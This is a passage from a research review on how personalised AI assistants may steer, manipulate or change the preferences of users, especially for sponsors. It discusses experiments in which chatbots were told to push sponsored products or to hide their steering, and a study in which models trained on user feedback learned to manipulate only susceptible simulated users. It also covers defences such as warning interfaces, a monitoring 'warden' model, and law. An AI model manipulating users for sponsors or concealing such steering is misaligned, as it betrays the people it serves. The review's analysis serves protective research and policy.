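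Poor customers didn't always do better. With reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick brought up the sponsored flight for 53% of poor customers and 31% of rich ones. The researchers also tested requests for help with money troubles, with a payday lender as the sponsor. Payday loans are very expensive and can trap people in debt. Liu told Yashee of *The Indian Express* that all but one of the models recommended the lender more than 60% of the time.

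No real person bought anything in these tests, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The results show how models behave when an operator encourages them to favour sponsors, not how often operators do so. The tendency may also be easy to disrupt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user could remove the preference for sponsored products by briefly asking for a table, except when the products were harmful, such as the loans.

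A sponsor could influence the questions an assistant asks as well as what it recommends. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated shopping agents rather than human shoppers. Suppose the sponsored heat pump is quiet but expensive. An assistant could ask the homeowner three questions about noise and none about her budget, then recommend the pump that best fits her answers. Its reasoning would follow from what she said, but its choice of questions would have biased the result.

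### The case that tailoring helps

A buyer often doesn't know that the right product exists. A homeowner may never have heard of a heat pump small enough for her house, and a company that makes one has a good reason to tell her. If the assistant knows the size of her house, it can show her the company's advertisement instead of twenty others, which serves both her and the company.

Conversation could improve this matching because it reveals what someone needs at a given moment. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* gives the example of a family planning a holiday in New York, whose conversation moves from sights to hotels, transport and costs. A hotel advertisement might be useful once they start discussing hotels, but a nuisance before that.

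Some of Tang and colleagues' participants saw such benefits. One learned about travel-planning websites, which they said they had never thought of using. Another disliked advertisements in a cover letter but found them useful in advice on cleaning a bathroom. Advertising can also pay for assistants that people would otherwise have to buy or go without.

Tailoring has also helped people outside commerce. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that materials tailored to the reader's characteristics were better at changing health behaviour. If such a leaflet helps someone stop smoking, its influence benefits her.

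These examples depend on tailoring that serves the person's own aims. An assistant that knows the homeowner has a newborn and a failing boiler could use this to find her a pump that an installer can fit this week, or to judge how much she would pay in a hurry.

### Measurements that would tell help from exploitation

We can't distinguish these uses by sales or clicks, because both uses would increase them. Satisfaction is little better as a measure, because people's ratings of the AI hardly changed when their stock rankings did, and unlabelled advertisements could improve a chatbot's ratings. Even a measure called "social welfare" may leave out the user, as in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, which defines it as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform.

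A better measure would be how much a purchase is worth to the buyer, minus what she paid. Researchers could estimate this by letting her compare all the options with full information, as a check on the assistant's choice. They could then vary separately whether the assistant has a profile and whether it has a sponsor. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look for heat pumps:

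| Average benefit to the buyer | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Without a sponsor | £400 | £700 |
| With a sponsor | £350 | £250 |

Without a sponsor, the assistant uses the buyer's profile to find her a more suitable pump, which leaves her £300 better off. With a sponsor, the same profile leaves her £100 worse off. The sponsor costs her £50 if the assistant knows nothing about her and £450 if it has her profile. An experiment that varied only the profile or only the sponsor would not show that the effect of each depends on the other.

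The bottom right figure could also have been £600, in which case the sponsor would still cost the buyer something, but she would be better off with the profile than without it. Researchers would have to measure the effect for each kind of product, because a sponsor with the best heat pump would do less harm than one with the worst.

An average benefit could hide large losses for some people, so researchers should report the benefit separately by income and experience. They should also record what the assistant asked. If the assistant stopped asking about running costs whenever the sponsored pump was expensive to run, researchers could detect the steering before anyone bought anything.

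Researchers could also tell buyers about the sponsorship afterwards and let them exchange the product for free. Someone who keeps her heat pump after seeing the alternatives was probably well served, even if she was shown the advertisement because of her profile. Researchers would need to ask her again after a winter, when she knows what the heat pump costs to run and whether the baby's room stays warm.

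## Whether asking and adapting over time change what people want

An assistant may spend months asking a buyer what she wants and adapting to her replies, which could change her preferences. If she still likes her heat pump after a winter, her satisfaction could mean either that the assistant found the right pump for her or that it changed her preferences to suit the pump.

### Asking about a plan can change what people do

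Before language models existed, psychologists had found that asking people about a behaviour could affect it, which they call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, describe a study that asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who hadn't been asked. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* mentions a study in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

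Most studies find much smaller effects. Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have gone for a health check anyway, this would raise the share to about 60%. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, which would raise the share from half to between 52% and 53%.

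Even that figure may be too high. In six of the trials, the researchers had preregistered their plans (published them in advance), which makes a disappointing result harder to hide. Those six trials, with about 59,000 participants, had an average effect of −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37. Miles and colleagues still consider the effect genuine, though small and inconsistent. The preregistered trials covered behaviours as different as cancer screening and drinking, so questions may affect some behaviours and not others. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) had already concluded that the case for using the effect in public health was limited.

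Seven of the 43 trials used interviews, the closest equivalent to a chatbot's questions. Their average effect was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

Behaviour can also change without a change in preference. One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so the person acts on it more consistently. An assistant that asks the homeowner whether she plans to replace her boiler before winter might only prompt her to do what she already wanted. Other explanations are that the question makes people uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, or that imagining an action makes it seem more likely. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

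### A check for shifted preferences

In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues checked whether answering questions written by a model shifted people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering the questions with the share who said yes after writing their own instructions. The two shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the questioning had not shifted people's preferences. They did not report a statistical test.

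The groups were too small to justify such a firm conclusion. For articles and for the ethics of stealing bread, about 90 people answered a model's questions and 30 wrote instructions. If half of the instruction-writers said yes to a particular case, the other group's share would have had to differ by about 29 percentage points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For email addresses, where the groups had 58 and 26 people, the difference would have had to be about 33 points. A shift in the same direction across many cases would have been easier to detect, but an effect that changed one person in ten on a single case could easily have gone unnoticed.

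The comparison could also have missed changes that cancelled out. If the questions put one person off an article and won another over to it, the share who said yes would stay the same. Nobody judged the cases before the questioning, so the researchers couldn't check whether individuals had changed their minds. The people who wrote instructions had also spent up to five minutes thinking about what they wanted, which may have affected them as much as answering questions affected the others.

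Participants did report that the model's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially about bread and email addresses, so some of them may have changed their minds in ways that don't show up in the group averages.

### Making people easier to predict

A system has little opportunity to change someone in five minutes of questions. It has more if it adapts to them for months, and its training may reward it for changing them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommendation system whose developer scores it by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by learning what users like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm causes.

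The system might drive away the users who are hardest to predict, or it might change the interests of those who stay. It can do either without planning to, because training reinforces whatever improves the score. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is what its designers want.

The formula that Li and colleagues use to judge an elicitation policy has the same ambiguity. It favours a small gap between a person's judgements and the model's predictions, whichever of the two moves towards the other.

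Suppose an assistant suggests a heating setting to the homeowner each evening, either warm or economical, and its developer scores it by how often she accepts. At first she wants the warm setting on 60% of evenings. One version of the assistant asks about her day and then suggests the setting she wants 80% of the time, without changing her tastes. Another version suggests the warm setting every evening. She accepts 60% of its suggestions in the first week, but she gets used to a warmer house, and the rate rises by 5 points a week until it levels off at 95%. With these invented figures, the two versions would score as follows:

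| Period | Asks about her day | Always suggests warm |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 80% | 60% |
| First 4 weeks | 80% | 67.5% |
| First 10 weeks | 80% | 81% |
| First 20 weeks | 80% | 88% |

A developer who compared the versions over a month would keep the one that asks the user what she wants. If the comparison ran for ten weeks or more, the developer would instead keep the one that changes what the user wants, and might take its higher score as proof that it had identified her preferences more accurately.

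Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in the training method can have a similar effect. In a simple game, a program could gain half a point by defecting in the current round, but it would then lose a full point in the next. The researchers wanted it to consider only the current round and so defect, which ordinary training almost always taught it to do. They then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs trained this way often learned to cooperate for the sake of later rounds, although the researchers hadn't changed the reward.

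The researchers also simulated a news service. The outer layer made the service's predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only once the predictions were more than 60% accurate, so stronger systems may be more prone to it. Rotating the programs among several copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service. The readers were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. The simulation shows that training can exploit such a tendency, but it doesn't measure how strong the tendency is in people.

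Training a language model on users' approval creates a similar incentive. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A reviewer reading 50 random conversations would find, on average, only one with a susceptible user.

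This result suggests that average effects can hide one use of personal knowledge. Such knowledge might reveal which few people are easy to manipulate, even if it barely increases a model's influence over most people.

### Which preferences should count

The warm setting matches the homeowner's first-week tastes on 60% of evenings and her tastes two months later on 95%, so someone has to decide which tastes the assistant should serve.

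*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions, to cover preferences that change. In the standard model, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, reaches a new state *s*′ and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The reward represents what the person wants, and the function that assigns it never changes. The paper makes the reward also depend on the person's current preferences, θ, and writes it as *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′). The same event can then earn different rewards under the person's old and new preferences, and the system's own actions can affect which preferences the person has.

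They compared eight natural definitions of what it means for such a system to be aligned with a person. Each definition could either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. In the heating example, if the developer counts whatever the homeowner wants at the time, the version of the assistant that always suggests warmth eventually scores best. If the developer counts only what she wanted in the first week, the assistant can't adapt when she has a baby and needs a warmer house. An assistant that had to avoid influencing her at all couldn't tell her what each setting costs, because the answer might change her mind.

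### Five days of personalised advice

In *Tailored to you*, a September 2026 study by Google DeepMind researchers, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They discussed set topics, such as personal boundaries or how to approach a difficult conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the model. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory-based version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey-based version received a summary of a questionnaire everyone had completed beforehand, covering their personality, values, goals and recent life events. The researchers instructed both personalised versions to use the information subtly and not to say they had it. Participants still rated these versions as considerably more personalised than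 the control.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the model, thought it more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. They also revealed more about themselves. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Acceptance of sharing intimate information rose most, by 0.74 points, while acceptance of seeking advice rose by 0.17.

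Personalisation did not significantly affect how close people felt to the model, how competent, useful or appropriate they found it, or how much they liked it. Nor did it significantly affect their confidence in their own abilities, their comfort with asking a chatbot for advice, or their regret about what they had shared. According to a caption in the paper, the survey-based version may have increased regret and the memory-based version may have made the chatbot seem less creepy, but neither difference was significant.

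The researchers also tested whether personalisation made people rely too much on AI. Participants listed possible uses for a paperclip and could use suggestions from an AI. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalised groups did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions, though the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones.

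Personalisation did affect some attitudes. The table shows differences from the control group, in points on the rating scales:

| Outcome | Memory-based | Survey-based |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act on the first day's advice | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Acceptability of seeking advice from chatbots | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Acceptability of seeking care from chatbots | −0.18 | Not significant |
| Comfort with asking an expert for advice | Not significant | +0.30 |

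What the model knew can't fully explain the first row, because the memory-based version had no memories on the first day. It had the same personalisation instructions as the survey-based version, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. Willingness to act on advice then rose faster in the survey group than in the control group.

Personal disclosures increased faster in the memory group than in the control group, but people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate. They may have revealed more without realising it.

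The researchers report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. *Tailored to you* also cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which flattering AI made human interaction less satisfying over time. If an assistant has that effect, its users may come to prefer it partly because it has made the alternatives less appealing.

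The study doesn't show whether personalisation changed what people wanted in life, because the researchers measured values and goals only in the first questionnaire. All three groups also talked to an AI and answered daily questions about it, so the changes they shared could have come from the conversations, the questions, or getting used to the study.

### Learning, reflection and manipulation

Suppose the homeowner wanted a new gas boiler in March and wants a heat pump in October, after months of talking to an assistant. Her preference may have changed because she learned something. For example, she may have believed that heat pumps couldn't warm old houses until the assistant showed her good evidence that they can. In that case, she still wants a warm house, and she would probably go back to preferring gas if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

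Reflection can change a preference without any new facts, as when an assistant's question leads a homeowner to weigh building work against emissions for the first time. Researchers could test how much the question influenced her by asking similar homeowners the same thing in different words. If their answers varied little with the wording, they probably came from the homeowners' own priorities. A large difference would mean that whoever wrote the question helped to choose the preference, perhaps without meaning to.

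The assistant may instead have manipulated her, for instance with the invented grant deadline. She might reject her new preference once she found out. She might also have grown fond of the heat pump by then and want to keep it, but the assistant would still have manipulated her.

Some changes are hard to classify. When the homeowner gets used to a warmer house, she may be learning how much she enjoys it, which she could discover only by trying it. Or the assistant may be exploiting her tendency to like whatever is familiar. How often she accepts the warm setting doesn't show which is happening, because it would be the same in either case.

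Krueger and colleagues would remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences. They wouldn't give it an incentive to preserve those preferences, because they don't want to stop people changing them in response to good arguments or evidence. The heating assistant has an incentive to change her preferences because its score rises as her tastes narrow. Removing that incentive wouldn't guarantee that her tastes stayed the same, since a system can also change people as a side effect.

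Her consent doesn't show why her preferences changed either. In March, she might have agreed to let the assistant remember her answers, adapt to her and help her discover what she likes. She couldn't have known which preferences she would end up with, and the same agreement could have preceded learning, reflection or manipulation. It may have entitled the company to use her information. But to find out why she changed her mind, someone would have to examine what the assistant told her and what its training rewarded. Asking for her approval in October wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant may have shaped the preferences she would use to judge it.

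## Which protections have been tried, and what they do

If an assistant can shape the preferences its users later judge it by, they need protection before or during the conversation. Protections can limit what the assistant asks, what it infers and stores, or how it uses that knowledge. They can also tell users what the assistant is doing. Most experiments have tested labels and warnings, perhaps because researchers can add them to a chat window without help from the company that runs the model.

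### Limiting what the assistant learns

A rule could stop an assistant from asking for details it doesn't need, such as a user's age when the question is about radiators. Such a rule would still allow much of what Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot drew out, because the chatbot's questions followed from what people had just said.

Users can also reveal less. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would remember from a message, warns the user if that would be sensitive, and suggests a different wording. The homeowner, for example, might ask which heat pumps hold a bedroom at a steady temperature without mentioning the newborn. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. However, the predictions are rough. They come from open models trained to imitate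 ChatGPT's memory, and the predicted entries scored only about 60% for similarity in meaning to the real ones.

They also checked that a reworded message still asked for the same thing by measuring how close its meaning was to the original's, but this doesn't show that the answer would be as good. For example, an assistant that doesn't know about the baby can't warn the homeowner that the installation might leave her without heating for two days.

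Sensors are harder to guard against than questions, because the user can't see what they pick up. In the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, the headset looked and felt the same whether or not the chatbot received the wearer's heart rate. They recommend offering a mode with no sensing, but users would still have to trust that sensing was actually off.

### Memory that users can inspect and correct

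ChatGPT creates most of its memories without a request from the user. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories donated by people who had obtained their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. Only 4% of the memories followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. The researchers identified these requests by looking for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some.

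Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive details, such as health or religion, unless the user asks it to. Yet 7% of the memories contained special-category data under the GDPR, which includes data on health and religion. Users had requested only 4% of all the memories, so ChatGPT must have stored some of this data without being asked. The 7% is approximate, because GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

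About half the memories recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. Most of the memories (84%) came directly from what the user had said. The homeowner would have most reason to check the other 16%.

She has some ways to do this. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that ChatGPT lets users delete conversations and remove items from its memory, and that Gemini lets them delete single prompts. But deleting a fact doesn't delete other information that implies it. In one of the paper's examples, after two earlier messages were removed, a model could still work out where a user was from two later ones. If the homeowner deletes her message about the baby, her questions about night-time temperatures and quiet fans may still reveal it. Deleting the whole conversation is safer, but she would then have to explain her house again.

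*Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes a memory that sorts facts into labelled categories, such as lasting facts about identity and short-lived ones about today's plans. Users could see why the system kept a fact, move it to another category or change how long the system keeps it. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted similar controls, including timed deletion. The paper suggests that their hardest problem may be managing information the model inferred about them.

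*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* tested a way to make such inferences visible. Its tool drew conclusions about people from their exported ChatGPT histories and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 conclusions about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one conclusion that made them uncomfortable, because it misrepresented them or was something they didn't want the system to have or use. Some wanted errors corrected, while others accepted a conclusion as accurate but wanted to restrict who could use it.

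Letting people correct their profiles does no harm to useful personalisation, and usually improves it. If the homeowner can see that the assistant has marked her as short of money, she can explain that her brother is sharing the cost. But her correction also makes the profile more useful to a sponsor, who now knows she can afford the expensive pump.

### Limiting what the knowledge is for

The same 18 users were generally comfortable with ChatGPT's provider making and using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. A rule limiting what the inferences may be used for could follow that distinction. The assistant could use what it knows about the newborn to help the homeowner choose a pump, but not to help a sponsor decide how to sell them one. In principle, the profile would keep most of its usefulness to the homeowner, and the main cost would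 fall on whoever would have earned money from the advertising.

Few studies have tested such limits directly, but one experiment shows how much depends on what a sponsor is allowed to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a Kindle book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. Some chatbots only showed those books first, with neutral descriptions, while others were instructed to persuade people to choose them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no steering as zero.

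| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

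People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. A rule that let sponsors pay for position but not for the model's advocacy would therefore have removed most of the effect while still allowing advertising. The researchers did not vary whether the chatbot had a profile of the customer, so the result shows the effect of what the model does for a sponsor, not of what it knows about the customer.

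An outsider would struggle to check whether a company was keeping to such a limit, because the company can do the matching inside its own systems.

### Labels and disclosures

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from being persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information.

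Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved them only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. The researchers disclosed everything at once, so they can't say which part mattered. Perhaps it was the order to conceal, which an honest campaign would not have given. A health service that disclosed its aim of helping people stop smoking might lose less of its influence, or just as much, which would be a drawback of disclosure.

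The book experiment was less encouraging. Labelling the sponsored books and warning people about promotion lowered the share who chose one by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Relative to the 20% expected from random choice, the label and warning removed about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, whereas disclosing the campaign's instructions removed half. People may reasonably still like the sound of a novel they know is sponsored, and the label didn't describe what the chatbot would do to sell it.

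Neither experiment disclosed personalisation. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, did, in three studies with 1,767 people in total. They showed people political advertisements from Facebook, some of which suited their level of openness, one of the Big Five traits. A pop-up on half of the matching advertisements warned that the text seemed tailored to the reader. Participants then rated how persuasive each advertisement was, on a five-point scale:

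| | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Study 2a | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Study 2b | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the advantage from matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could therefore have removed more than half of that advantage and still been judged to have no meaningful effect. The studies show that the warning didn't eliminate the advantage. They measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether anyone changed their mind.

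Some readers may have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, because it told them the advertisement suited them. In an earlier study, *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, people learned about their own personalities before they saw any advertisements. According to Carrella and colleagues, this helped people spot the targeted ones, but the study did not measure whether it made them harder to persuade.

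Halfway through each session, Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was sensing their body signals. Before the disclosure, using these signals raised the chatbot's persuasiveness ratings by 1.42 points; afterward, it raised them by 0.33 points. The signals' effect on people's opinions didn't detectably shrink, but with only 24 participants, a sizable change could have gone unnoticed. Since the disclosure always came at the same point, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. If the pattern is real, disclosure made the chatbot seem less persuasive but did little to reduce its effect on people's opinions.

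### Warnings during the conversation

DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues described in October 2026, tries to show users which sentences to distrust as the conversation unfolds, which a disclosure at the start can't do. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains which hidden aim it may serve. A summary counts the tactics used so far.

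The researchers tested the interface on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position without the interface and 3.3 points with it. Those with the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

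This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface had access to the plan, so it didn't have to detect the tactic itself. Two human annotators who tried to identify tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. The chatbot had no profile of the user, so the trial doesn't show how the interface would perform against personalised manipulation. Nobody used the interface with an honest assistant, so the effect of false alarms is unknown. The opening notice may also have produced much of the effect by itself.

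*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) measured that drawback. The warden is a second model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation. It can't see the first model's reasoning or block its messages. In the trial, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. In two of them, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or pick the fund that paid the broker most. Half of these AIs with hidden goals also received the person's Big Five personality scores and answers to questions about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing.

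Adversaries got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The table shows how the warden and the profile each changed their success rate, in percentage points:

| Decision | Effect of the warden | Effect of giving the adversary a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | −45 | +3.7 |
| Which files to let a coding assistant open | −39 | −0.2 |
| Which strategy to present to the board | −38 | +20.1 |
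| Which candidate to hire | −19 (not significant) | −18.8 |

None of the profile's effects was statistically significant, but the trial was small enough to miss a sizeable effect. The 20-point rise for the board presentation could therefore be real or noise. Wachowiak and colleagues don't report whether the warden protected people less well against adversaries with a profile, but they tested this in simulations where language models played the users. Without a warden, adversaries succeeded an estimated 27.7% of the time when they had no profile and 29.7% when they had one. With a warden, the figures were 4.4% and 4.2%. In these tests, adding a warden reduced adversaries' success far more than removing the profile would have. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

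The warden model was weaker than the adversary, which suggests that a user wouldn't need the most advanced model to protect her. It also worked from text alone, which Smith and colleagues' classifier had failed to do. The warden's job may have been easier because it didn't have to name the exact tactic, and most of the decisions had a better and a worse answer that it could check. For example, it told one investor to stick to their own calculations because the broker was playing down expected returns. It might do worse when the homeowner is choosing between two sensible heating systems.

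When the AI was honest, the warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 points. It sometimes treated ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering. How much this matters depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 conversations in 1,000 were manipulative, a warden with these error rates would prevent three or four successful manipulations and spoil about 85 good decisions. The two numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five were manipulative.

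Being manipulated may do more harm than being overcautious, and some of the false alarms did little damage. For example, people who refused to give a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the file it needed. Still, based on the numbers, it is better to switch a warden on for risky conversations, such as those with a sponsored sales agent, than to run it all the time. A warden also has to read everything the user says, so unless it runs on the user's own device, another system gets the material to build a profile of them.

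### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation partly through disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label that made roughly this disclosure and found it ineffective. They prefer the approach of the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which doesn't govern chatbots but requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they used personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria.

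Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some practices. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely.

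These conditions leave out much personalised influence. A sales agent that invents a grant deadline deceives the homeowner, but overpaying for a heat pump by a few hundred euros may not count as significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may cover an agent that exploits her poverty, but probably not one that exploits her dread of a cold house, because private fears are not among the vulnerabilities it lists.

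The GDPR covers more of the earlier steps. It applies to any information about an identifiable person, including inferences, and restricts companies from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. People can ask to see or correct their data, and can object to profiling for direct marketing. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless the person gives explicit consent or another exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveals these things indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. Article 9 does not list traits such as thrift, impatience and fear of failure, though these might be more useful to a persuader than someone's religion.

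China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed manipulation more directly than the AI Act does. It would have barred providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The draft is only a rough guide to companies' current obligations.

### Why inference and private manipulation escape the rules

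A rule on collection works when people can refuse to hand over a fact, but they get no such chance when an assistant infers one. The homeowner willingly tells the assistant about her boiler, her radiators and her budget because it needs these details to help her, and it can combine them into a conclusion she never agreed to share. Zaman and Garimella's results showed that removing the messages that state personal traits doesn't prevent this. A stricter rule would have to withhold the ordinary details too, which would leave the assistant little use to her.

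Rules on storage have a similar gap, because a model can draw a conclusion about a user while writing a reply and act on it without saving it. The homeowner could then inspect her whole profile and find nothing to correct.

Rules on manipulation face a different difficulty, because usually only the user and the company can see the conversation. A regulator can watch the same television advertisement as everyone else, but a sales agent may say something different to each customer. Customers are also unlikely to report manipulation, since they often don't notice it. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering when the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide the steering.

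Even with a transcript, a regulator would have to show that the homeowner would have chosen differently without the manipulation, and one conversation can't establish that. Regulators could instead test the system by sending it many simulated customers who differ only in wealth or worries and comparing the advice each one gets. They could also demand the company's instructions to the model, its logs and records of payments from its sponsors. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is difficult without such access. But manipulation that a model learned in training won't show up in its instructions.
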